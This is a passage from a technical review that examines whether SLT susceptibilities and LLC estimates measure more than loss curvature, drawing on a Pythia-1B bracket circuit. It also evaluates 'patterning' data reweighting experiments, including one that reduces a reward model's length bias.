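Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, $D$ is the same matrix for the difference between the token's loss and the average loss, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. The formula leaves out the whole-network baseline in the published estimator. It contains only curvatures and the sampler's settings, so if it reproduced the measured susceptibilities, there would be little reason to sample.

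### Random noise in place of the posterior

*Towards Spectroscopy* contains the first test of whether the loss landscape matters. Setting $n\beta = 0$ removes the loss from the posterior and leaves Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The researchers did this for Pythia-14M, using the same 780,000 tokens, 32 components and cluster search as before.

| | With the loss term ($n\beta = 3$) | Noise only ($n\beta = 0$) |
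|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Mean cluster size | 976 tokens | 567 tokens |
| Mean entropy of the tokens in a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Opening and closing quotation marks | separate clusters | no separation |
| `<` in opening HTML tags | four clusters | no cluster |
| `</` in closing HTML tags | two clusters | one cluster |

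With noise only, the 32 components respond to the tokens in almost the same way, so comparing components reveals less. The researchers conclude that the structure of the posterior contributes to what susceptibilities reveal.

The test shows that the usual draws are more than random noise. It was reasonable to worry that they weren't, since the loss has so little weight at $n\beta = 3$. But the number of clusters is a poor measure. The researchers say there is no clear way to measure cluster quality, and Pythia-70M yielded only 254 clusters with the loss term on, fewer than Pythia-14M yielded with noise. It is more convincing that the distinction between opening and closing quotation marks disappeared.

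But comparing susceptibilities with random noise is a weak test of whether they measure more than curvature, because the curvature formula also predicts that switching off the loss term will change the results. Suppose the average loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 10 in another, and a token's excess loss has the same curvature in both. With noise and $\gamma = 300$, the variance is 1/300 in both directions, so the steep direction contributes 100 times as much to the susceptibility. With the loss term on at $n\beta = 3$ and the same $\gamma$, the variances are 1/3,300 and 1/330, and the two contributions are equal. A few steep directions can therefore dominate under noise, which could hide finer distinctions between tokens even if susceptibilities measured only curvature.

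The noise may also have been too strong. Without the loss term, only $\gamma$ limits how far the weights move in steep directions, so the draws probably damage the network more. A badly damaged network gets worse at predicting nearly everything, which would also make one component explain most of the variance. *Towards Spectroscopy* reports only one noise level, and a run with weaker noise would help rule this out.

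A fairer baseline would be a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, which matches the posterior's curvature in every direction but none of its other features. Nobody seems to have tried this for susceptibilities. Ji and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for the local learning coefficient (LLC), using a circuit they had identified independently.

### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Their task uses strings of nested brackets, such as `( [ ] ( ) )`, with four bracket types and a depth of up to 16. Whenever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict its type. A simple algorithm does this with a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one whenever a bracket closes, so the next closing bracket must match the one on top. Because the correct contents of the stack are known at every position, one can check whether a network represents them.

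Pythia-1B's top prediction is the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its mistakes (77%) are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues found the circuit and gave 26 components a role without using the geometry of the loss. To find the circuit, they removed each of the 144 components in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until it recovered 80% of the original gap between the logits of a correct and an incorrect closing bracket. They then assigned the roles using attention patterns, probes and more targeted interventions.

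| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | MLP 0 and all eight heads in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs 1 to 5, heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 |
| Read which type of bracket must close | heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 |
| Convert that type into a closing bracket | MLP 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | MLPs 13 to 15 |

The evidence for the stack is strong. Ji and colleagues found 24 directions in activation space that represent the stack's contents. Removing them from the outputs of the second stage's components on new strings reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Removing three directions that represent the type of closing bracket from 15 later components reduced accuracy to 39.3%.

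However, the account is incomplete. When 24 of the components could write only along the directions that Ji and colleagues had named, the model kept 76% of the logit gap. With directions chosen by PCA, without any interpretation, it kept 90%, even though PCA used fewer directions for the attention heads. The stack directions also matter less in ordinary text, where removing them lowered accuracy on 177 closing brackets from 83.6% to 58.2%.

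The circuit also changes during training, so researchers can use it to test whether geometry shows when a component becomes important. On strings with two bracket types, of three layer 7 heads, 7:4 helped most at step 1,000, 7:5 at step 3,000 and 7:2 at the end of training. By step 32,000, removing either 7:4 or 7:5 improved the model's score.

### How much of the loss is curvature

Ji and colleagues measured how the model's predictions change when one component's weights move. They used the KL divergence from the trained model's predictions instead of the ordinary loss, so that the trained weights are an exact minimum even in the middle of training. They expressed each movement relative to the typical size of a weight in the same matrix, so at a radius $r$ of 0.1, each weight moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of a tenth of that size.

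Averaged over random directions, the divergence is

$$\text{average divergence} = A\,r^2 + B\,r^4 + \dots$$

$A$ is half the sum of the component's curvatures, and Ji and colleagues call it the Fisher trace. $B$, the coefficient of $r^4$, gives the first correction. There is no $r^3$ term because a move and its opposite are equally likely, so odd powers cancel. For example, if the divergence is $u^2/2 + u^4$ for a single weight, $A = 1/2$ and $B = 3$. At a radius of 0.1, the two terms are 0.005 and 0.0003, so the correction adds 6%.

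In Pythia-1B, the corrections are small as long as the weights stay close to their trained values. The table gives the median difference between the average divergence and the part that comes from curvature, across 33 components and all 154 training checkpoints.

| Radius | Difference from the curvature prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 9.8% |

An LLC estimate also depends on temperature. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures $m_1, m_2, \dots$, the estimate is

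$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{t\,m_i}{1+t\,m_i}$$

where $t$ is the inverse temperature times the squared radius. This is a soft count of constrained directions. A direction adds almost 1/2 if its curvature is far above $1/t$, and almost nothing if it is far below. Consider three directions with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01:

| $t$ | Soft count | Fisher trace times $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |
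| 1 | 0.75 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.495 | 505,050 |

When $t$ is small, the LLC estimate is the Fisher trace times a constant, and the steepest direction dominates it. When $t$ is large, the estimate approaches half the number of directions with any curvature, however steep they are.

Ji and colleagues estimated the distribution of curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, which gives the soft count at any temperature without sampling from a posterior. The count grows about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $t$ up to a million, and faster beyond that. It never levels off, so this model has no natural boundary between constrained and free directions. Any LLC estimate at these settings depends on where the chosen temperature puts the cutoff. The quartic correction to the count is negligible, about 0.03% at $t = 10{,}000$.

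For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling from a posterior with a radius of 0.1 and $t = 10$. Their sampler accepts or rejects each proposed move so that it targets the exact distribution. The estimates ranked the 144 components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997 on synthetic brackets and 0.999 on brackets in ordinary text. Most of the estimates used four chains of 768 steps for each component, while the Fisher trace used 32 random directions. Curvature alone could therefore provide practically all of the agreement with ablation at that checkpoint.

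### Curvature and causal effect during training

Ji and colleagues followed each component through training to test whether geometry and mechanism change together. Across 148 checkpoints, they compared the component's Fisher trace with how much ablating it changed the model's predictions. They had used the other six checkpoints to choose settings. Their main statistic is a partial rank correlation, which compares the order of the two sets of values after removing what the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step can predict.

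The median correlation over components is only 0.15 for the values themselves, but 0.51 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, where it is positive for 97% of components. For 33 components, the median correlation of changes was 0.55 on both the original strings and a new set, so it does not depend on one batch of text. Changes are also less likely to correlate by accident than two curves that both drift over time.

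However, most of this agreement is a trend shared across the whole model. The Fisher traces of different components rise and fall together, with a median correlation of 0.91 between pairs. Comparing a component's Fisher trace with the typical ablation effect of all components works almost as well as comparing it with the component's own:

| Measure of a component | Its own ablation effect | Median effect of all components | Effect of a random other component | Own effect, circuit components only |
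|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Soft count at $t$ = 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

All the figures are median correlations between changes at neighbouring checkpoints. The Fisher trace contains some information about the individual component, since it usually correlates better with that component's ablation effect than with another's. But someone using it to monitor a model would mostly learn that something had changed, and little about where.

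This is partly because a component's curvature depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints to find out where changes in the Fisher trace come from. On average, later parts of the network accounted for 44% of the change, earlier parts for 35%, and the component's own weights for only 21%. Susceptibilities should have the same problem, because they also measure a component by its effect on the final loss.

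The gain Fisher is much more specific. It measures how sharply the predictions change when one scales the component's whole output slightly up or down. An ablation scales the same output to zero, so the gain Fisher is in effect a small ablation, and their high correlation is not very surprising. Its practical advantage is that it requires no replacement value. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation (0.07 for changes).

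The soft count is also specific to its component, and it is the quantity closest to the theoretical LLC. But its correlation with ablation is only 0.09 for components in the circuit, where it would be most useful, compared with 0.47 for those outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grow in importance by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain.

Suppose a component has one weight $\theta$, trained to 1, and the model predicts a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $s\theta$. The LLC is 1/2 for any positive $s$, because exactly one direction is constrained. But setting $\theta$ to zero changes the predictions by a divergence of $s^2/2$, which rises from 0.5 to 50 as $s$ increases from 1 to 10. By this measure, the component becomes 100 times as important while its LLC stays the same.

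### What sampling adds beyond curvature

Ji and colleagues also ran ordinary SGLD on every component at every checkpoint. These are the chains that travelled far outside the region where predictions stay the same, and their estimates do contain more than curvature. Their partial correlation is −0.07 with the Fisher trace, and 0.50 with the quartic coefficient after controlling for the Fisher trace.

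The extra information is of little use for identifying what a component does. The quartic coefficient has a slightly negative correlation with the ablation effect (−0.24), and it changes in nearly the same way over training for all components. Its correlation with the SGLD estimates also drops to 0.15 for changes between checkpoints, so the SGLD estimates may share a broad trend with the quartic coefficient without following it closely.

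This matters for susceptibilities because their draws may also land far from the trained weights. At $\gamma = 300$, a typical weight in Pythia-1B could move five to ten times as far as the largest radius in the curvature test, where the quadratic approximation was already off by about 10%. Susceptibilities at that setting probably measure more than the curvature at the trained weights. It is harder to tell whether the additional part describes the trained network or the way a damaged one fails.

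Some mechanisms do not show up in curvature. Suppose a network with weights $a$ and $b$ outputs $a + b - ab$, and training sets both weights to 1. Removing either weight leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. If the weights move by $u$ and $v$ from their trained values, the squared error is $u^2v^2$, which has no curvature at those values. The Fisher information is therefore zero, while the quartic coefficient is 1 and the LLC is 1/2.

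The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B can compensate for one another in a similar way. At step 32,000, removing all eight together reduced the logit gap by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces followed the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03).

To detect such interactions, Ji and colleagues scaled the outputs of two components together and measured the part of the response that neither could produce alone. They compared this with the part of a joint ablation's effect that a linear model fails to predict. After controlling for the Fisher information, the median correlation on three new sets of strings was 0.14 to 0.16 for 43 pairs in the circuit and about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The correlation is weak, but it is the study's best evidence that geometry beyond curvature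 reflects a mechanism. It came from testing pairs directly, not from posterior sampling. Published susceptibilities move either one component or the whole network, so they could easily miss this kind of backup.

### Testing susceptibilities directly

All of this concerns the average loss, as in an LLC. Ji and colleagues did not measure susceptibilities, and they studied only one model on one synthetic task. The small corrections they found might not stay small for a covariance, because odd powers no longer have to cancel.

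Suppose a component's average loss is $50v^2 + 100v^3$, a token's excess loss is $100v^2 + 10v$, and $v$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The two quadratic terms contribute $10{,}000\,\sigma^4$ to the covariance. The cubic and linear terms contribute another $3{,}000\,\sigma^4$, because their product is an even function and doesn't average to zero. Reducing $\sigma$ shrinks both contributions by the same factor, so 23% of the covariance comes from something other than curvature however small $\sigma$ is. The corrections to the average loss, by contrast, disappear as $\sigma$ shrinks. In a real posterior, the cubic term also skews the draws, which can reduce the $3{,}000\,\sigma^4$ contribution, cancel it or reverse its sign.

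This is the effect of cubic terms that Elliott and Murfet describe, and because of it, susceptibilities could well measure more than the Fisher information does. But no published work seems to have measured how large the effect is in a language model.

The tools to test this exist. Ji and colleagues draw from Gaussians with the right curvature in Pythia-1B and evaluate the loss at each sampled change to the weights and at its opposite. Doing the same with each token's loss would split a susceptibility into an even part, which is mostly curvature when the changes are small, and an odd part, which contains the cubic effect. If the network is not exactly at a minimum, the odd part would also include the product of two ordinary gradients, but computing that product takes little compute and no sampling.

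The 3-million-parameter transformer would be the easiest place to start. One could build its response matrix from the curvature formula and check whether the second principal component still picks out the induction circuit. If it did, the best result for susceptibilities so far would not require posterior sampling. For Pythia-14M, one could repeat the cluster search and see whether the quotation marks separate again. One could also test whether susceptibilities to closing brackets identify the 26 components of the bracket circuit, and the changes in layer 7, better than the gain Fisher does.

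Test networks with known answers would also help, like the deep linear networks in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark. There seems to be no such benchmark for susceptibilities, so a difference between the SGLD estimate and the curvature formula could come from real structure or from sampling error.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, offer a good model for comparing a covariance with a curvature-based rival. They study the version of a susceptibility in which the observable is the loss on another example. For a regular model, its leading term is the classical influence function,

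$$-\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell$$

where $\nabla\phi$ and $\nabla\ell$ are the gradients of the two losses and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. So here too there is a formula that needs only derivatives at the trained weights.

Kreer and colleagues compare their method with EK-FAC, a leading way of approximating that formula. On an image classifier, the two methods often pick similar or identical training images as the most influential. More importantly, Kreer and colleagues retrained models on altered data to test which method better predicted the results. Their covariance method matched the best existing methods and often beat strong ones.

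Retraining is a much better test than counting clusters, because its outcome does not depend on either method. But beating EK-FAC would not by itself show that sampling captures more than curvature, since EK-FAC only approximates the curvature and covers only some types of layer. A test for susceptibilities should use a network small enough to compute the curvature formula exactly. Researchers could then shift the training data, retrain, and check whether the sampled susceptibilities predict the changes in each component better than the formula does.

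## Changing training data with susceptibilities

Patterning uses susceptibilities to choose how to change a model's training data. Researchers decide how they want the model to change, calculate how much weight each training example should get, and retrain on the reweighted data. *Patterning* introduced the method in January 2026 with very small networks. In September, *Patterning in Practice* applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

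### From a target to a weight for each example

A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. Suppose a reward model has learned to prefer long answers. We can take two losses as observables, one on easy pairs, where the better answer is longer, and one on hard pairs, where it is shorter. With only three training pairs, the response matrix $\chi$ might be:

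| | Pair 1: short answer marked better | Pair 2: long answer marked better | Pair 3: equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy loss | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Hard loss | −1 | 2 | −1 |

A positive entry means that more weight on the pair raises the loss. Each row sums to zero, as susceptibilities over the whole training set should.

To make the model care less about length, we could ask for the easy loss to rise by 1 and the hard loss to fall by 1. This is the target, $d\mu = (1,-1)$. Leaving out a constant factor, the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$ gives the smallest change in the weights that should achieve it:

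$$s = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu, \qquad \chi\chi^\top = \begin{pmatrix}6&-3\\-3&6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1/9\\-1/9\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each pair's column by these last two numbers and adding gives $s = (1/3, -1/3, 0)$. In retraining, each pair gets the weight $1 + \alpha s$, where $\alpha$ sets the intervention's strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 1.33, 0.67 and 1. Pair 3 keeps its weight because it lowers both losses equally. With $\alpha = 4$, pair 2 would have weight −0.33, so retraining would push the model to get that pair wrong.

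When two observables respond almost identically, a small error in the susceptibilities can have a large effect on the weights. Suppose the rows of $\chi$ were (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0.1, −1.1). The same target would then need changes of about 7, −14 and 6. If the second row were really (1, 0.05, −1.05), the changes would be about twice as large. Elliott and Murfet recommend ridge regularisation, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of $\chi\chi^\top$ before inverting it. *Patterning in Practice* used the plain pseudo-inverse and did not test whether regularisation would make a difference.

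### Preventing or strengthening the induction circuit

The first experiment in *Patterning* used the 3-million-parameter transformer. If the target is the pattern of heads in one principal component, the formula gives the matching pattern of tokens. The researchers chose the second component, which pairs the induction circuit with induction patterns. They gave a new weight to the tokens with the most negative scores, kept the weight at 1 for tokens with positive scores, and interpolated for the tokens in between. They then trained four networks from scratch at each setting.

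| Weight on the strongest induction tokens | Induction heads | Second component's share of variance (first network) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | formed earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | formed earlier, often three | 2.16% |

The circuit therefore responded as predicted. Oddly, the second component explained a smaller share of the variance at weight 4 than at weight 1, even though the circuit was stronger, so that share is not a reliable measure of a circuit's strength. All three changes to the weights also raised the loss on ordinary text.

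One would expect removing repeated pairs from the training objective to prevent a circuit that predicts them. A simple text search could also find these tokens, and *Patterning* does not compare this with using susceptibilities. Computing the susceptibilities takes about 500 times as much compute as training the network, so they need to do better than a text search.

### Choosing between two algorithms

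The second experiment builds on work by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained small transformers to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. Their training data left out strings like `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Its answers on the excluded strings show which rule it learned.

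Both rules fit the data perfectly, so in theory the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) has the higher Bayesian posterior probability. The researchers wanted to raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of the trained networks, then compared the three closest to the nesting rule with the three closest to the counting rule. If the two rows of the response matrix are orthogonal and equally long, the ideal change in a string's weight is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

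Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more of one parenthesis than the other, and their closing parentheses tend to run ahead of the opening ones. The researchers generated thousands of new strings of each kind, rather than reweighting the original ones, and used them to replace 37% or 67% of the negative examples. They trained 100 networks on each dataset.

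| Training data | Predicted effect | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | more networks that count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | more networks that check nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and all 100 networks in the second row learned to count, even though the two rules agree on every string in all three datasets.

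The evidence for the LLC explanation was weaker. "Almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution unchanged, as intended. "Almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting. The relative change still favoured nesting, so the experiment succeeded, though not for the predicted reason.

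A simpler explanation is also possible. In an "almost equal" string, the counts differ by only two, but closing parentheses often outnumber opening ones partway through, which is an easy clue for a network that detects it. An "almost nested" string has almost no such clue until the end. Someone might have designed both datasets this way without measuring anything, although here the susceptibilities led to the choice of these strings.

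### A reward model that prefers long answers

*Patterning in Practice* started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open model from Google. The researchers trained it as a reward model on 74,508 pairs from a public dataset called Skywork-Reward-Preference. If the better answer scores $r^+$ and the other $r^-$, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}$$

This is 0.13 when the better answer is ahead by 2 points and 2.13 when it is behind by 2.

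RM-Bench measures bias with 1,327 prompts. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On the Easy split the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on the Normal split the styles match, and on the Hard split the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The reward model chose correctly on 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

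The observables were the average losses on the three splits, and the target was (2, −1, −2), with $\alpha = 250$. The resulting weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5% were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the labels and used the weight's absolute value. A second version used 15 observables, one for each split in each of five subject areas, and swapped the labels for 18% of the pairs.

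| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three observables | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

All figures are means over five training runs. With three observables, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), while the overall score fell by 0.4 points. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The model became much less biased but no better at judging answers in general, since it lost about as much accuracy on Easy as it gained on Hard. The target also included a lower loss on Normal comparisons, but accuracy on them fell slightly.

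The improvement was uneven. Hard accuracy rose by 36.0 points on chat prompts, 13.7 on maths and 0.3 on code. Chat makes up a quarter of the overall RM-Bench score, so its 129 prompts account for about 63% of the overall gain.

At this strength, the linear formula predicts changes in the losses about as large as the losses themselves, but it is valid only for much smaller changes. *Patterning in Practice* therefore uses the formula only to guide the direction of the change, and the researchers chose the target and $\alpha$ by trying several combinations.

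### What the weights did

Pairs in which the better answer was much longer tended to get lower weights, but the correlation between weight and difference in length was only −0.23. Among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no correlation with bullet points, headings or numbered lists.

The researchers also tried weights based on length alone. Accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy, rose to 72.0% on Hard, and dropped by 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, another benchmark. They concluded that a trivial length correction doesn't match patterning. But the correction they tested was extreme. Within the range it covered, it swapped the labels of every pair in which the better answer's length advantage was more than about 0.4 standard deviations above average. They acknowledge that a gentler version might work better. Until someone tries one, it is hard to say how much the susceptibilities add.

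The most useful result came from a drop in accuracy on RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer them. On the Easy comparisons for these prompts, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% with three observables.

The researchers suspected training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs in which only the worse response was a refusal and the better one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had swapped labels. Other pairs with a similar difference in length had an average weight of 0.56, so length explained only part of the reduction in weight.

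They then set these weights, which belonged to fewer than 3% of the pairs, back to 1 and retrained. The fall in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard comparisons rose slightly, from 14.2 points to 14.6. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, other researchers could look for side effects in the same way. In the version with 15 observables, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points even without this correction.

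### The benchmark that set the target also scored the result

The observables and the headline scores both came from the same 1,327 RM-Bench prompts. Three losses are too few to encode the answers to that many prompts, so the model can't have memorised them. But the weights could still favour training pairs that suit these particular prompts and ways of rewriting answers.

RewardBench 2 is the main independent check, since its prompts weren't used in the observables. But the researchers consulted it when choosing the target and $\alpha$, so it isn't fully held-out. Accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points with three observables and by 4.3 with fifteen. The fifteen-observable target did better than the three-observable one on RM-Bench overall but worse on RewardBench 2, as would be expected if it overfitted RM-Bench. Calculating the susceptibilities from half of the RM-Bench prompts and scoring on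 the other half would be an easy way to test this.

### Comparison with a sparse autoencoder

The closest competitor is SteerRM (Sun and colleagues, 2026). It finds features related to Markdown formatting in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and suppresses them while the reward model runs, so it needs no retraining. *Patterning in Practice* cites SteerRM's best gain on Hard comparisons as 10.3 points, or 13.2 when Sun and colleagues used RM-Bench samples to choose the features. Both results come from other reward models, based on Llama 3.1 8B.

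Patterning's 14.2-point gain is therefore comparable to SteerRM's best result, but not clearly better. When SteerRM gained 10.3 points on Hard, it lost 5.5 on Easy and gained 1.6 overall. Patterning with 15 observables had almost the same effect, gaining 10.2 on Hard, losing 5.6 on Easy and gaining 1.7 overall. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, before any retraining.

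The work of estimating susceptibilities would matter less if one set of weights worked for many models. The researchers used the weights from the 9B model to train three others without estimating new susceptibilities.

| Reward model | Hard gain, three observables | Hard gain, fifteen observables | SteerRM on a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | +8.3 | +5.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | +6.7 | – |
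| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | +1.9 | +9.2 |

The weights transferred very well within the Gemma 2 family, but on Llama both gains were less than two standard errors from zero. *Patterning in Practice* takes the transfer to suggest that the weights capture something about the data itself. The Llama result counts against a strong version of this claim, since the training data were the same.

### Data attribution without components

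The observables in the reward-model study were benchmark losses, so no row of the response matrix corresponded to an attention head or an MLP layer. The researchers did not look for a circuit that prefers long answers. The study shows that susceptibilities can identify which training examples to change, a task usually called data attribution, but not that they can reveal the internal structure of a 9-billion-parameter model. Influence functions are also used for data attribution, but the study does not compare patterning with them.

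It is also unclear how much the posterior contributed. The sampler used $n\beta = 300$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$, so the second derivative of the loss in a direction had to reach about 167 to halve the variance of the draws in that direction. The threshold was 100 in the smaller Pythia models. In most directions, the draws may have been close to random noise. With small random noise, the susceptibility of one loss to another is proportional to the dot product of their gradients, so weights calculated from those dot products would be a natural baseline.

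### Ordinary training is not Bayesian sampling

Patterning calculates its data weights from a Bayesian posterior, but the retraining uses ordinary gradient descent. *Patterning*'s argument for choosing between algorithms assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours, which the paper calls a hypothesis.

This gap is one of the open questions in a debate about singular learning theory that began with Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse's main objection, which is separate from this gap, is that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise well, because it doesn't specify which functions they tend to learn. His example is a 15-parameter model of polynomials in which an intuitively less plausible function has the lower learning coefficient. So a low learning coefficient needn't mean simplicity in the ordinary sense, although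 Skalse expects the two to be correlated in real networks.

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender of the theory agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise. He thought it comes close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalise at all, provided that several gaps can be closed, including the one between the posterior and gradient descent. Another commenter thought this gap mattered more than many people realise. Networks learning modular addition sometimes memorise the examples when a solution that generalises is available, and he saw no way to explain this without treating the posterior and gradient descent as very different.

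Even a network that did learn by Bayesian updating might not follow the theory closely. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that the theory's predictions become exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and that with finite data the errors could be enormous in a model with many parameters.

These objections matter most for the parentheses experiment, whose explanation depends on the posterior preferring the solution with the lower LLC, and less for the reward model. If the loss on a training pair and the loss on Hard comparisons tend to fall together as the weights move, gradient steps on that pair will often help with Hard comparisons too. Patterning could therefore work well in practice even if the posterior describes training poorly.

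### Measuring what continued training does

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (November 2026) measured responses by continuing to train one-layer transformers that were learning addition modulo 97. From each of 114 checkpoints, the experiment tripled the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for 200 steps, then compared the test loss with that of an otherwise identical run without the change. It repeated this three times per checkpoint with different batches of data.

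After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the combined variance from checkpoints and repeated runs, so a checkpoint's response was highly repeatable. That share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, as random differences between runs built up.

Fifteen measurements of a checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients partly predicted how its response would differ from the average for its own run, and they contained some information beyond the loss and the overall size of the weights. However, they did not clearly help to find checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. They appeared to improve this matching by 16%, but 30% of placebo versions, with the extra information shuffled between runs, did at least as well.

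The experiment doesn't directly test patterning, because none of the 15 measurements was a susceptibility and the intervention changed the optimiser instead of the data. One could test patterning with the same design by continuing training for a few hundred steps on slightly reweighted data and comparing the change in each observable with its susceptibility. That would be closer to what a susceptibility measures than retraining from the beginning on heavily reweighted data. The failed matching across runs is also a reason for caution about using susceptibilities to compare separately trained networks. The successful transfer between Gemma 2 models is more encouraging, but it concerns which training pairs to reweight, not whether two networks are in the same state.

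## How far weight-space methods have scaled

The largest model with published susceptibilities seems to be the 9-billion-parameter reward model. *Towards Spectroscopy* acknowledged in early 2026 that nobody had demonstrated the method at frontier scale, and Ji and colleagues listed no larger model when they reviewed earlier work in November. The patterning experiments included a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but reused the 9B model's data weights for it. No frontier laboratory seems to have published susceptibilities.

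A method can run on a large model and still return mostly noise, so it helps to ask four separate questions about scaling: whether the computation is feasible, whether the estimates contain more signal than noise, whether larger models yield richer structure, and whether the results help with a practical task.

| Quantity | Largest language model | Evidence that the values are meaningful at that size |
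|---|---|---|
| Susceptibilities of individual components | Pythia-1.4B | clusters from Pythia-14M stay together |
| Susceptibilities of benchmark losses | 9B reward model | retraining reduced a bias towards long answers |
| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | Pythia-6.9B | rises as the model becomes harder to compress |
| Bayesian influence between tokens | Pythia-2.8B | selected examples |
| Spectrum of the Hessian | OpenAI's 120B open-weight model | none so far |

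### What a response matrix costs

Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of susceptibilities for one checkpoint as

$$mC(T + kF)$$

Here $m$ is the number of components, $C$ is the number of SGLD draws (roughly 100), $T$ is the cost of a training step, $k$ is the number of datasets and $F$ is the cost of a forward pass. For each component and each draw, the sampler takes a step and then runs the model on every dataset to record the model's losses.

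A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Each draw requires one training step, plus one forward pass on each of the 13 datasets to record losses, for a total equivalent to about 16 forward passes. With 100 draws for each of 384 attention heads, the total is about 614,000 forward passes.

Baker and colleagues paid around $2,000 to do this for one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and $5,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. Both models have 384 heads, so the difference comes from the size of the network. Pythia-1.4B has 3.4 times as many weights and cost 2.5 times as much.

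The runs in *Towards Spectroscopy* were more demanding because the sampler took many steps between draws. For Pythia-1.4B, it took 160 steps per draw, with four chains of 100 draws for each of 410 components, or about 26 million steps in total. Each step used 16 text samples, for a total of 420 million, whereas Pythia-1.4B processed about 146 million during training. If the samples were equally long, sampling around one checkpoint took nearly three times as much compute as training the model. The two largest models each used 40 Nvidia H200 GPUs, and the smaller ones used at least 16. Every run finished within five days, so the largest took at most 4,800 GPU-hours.

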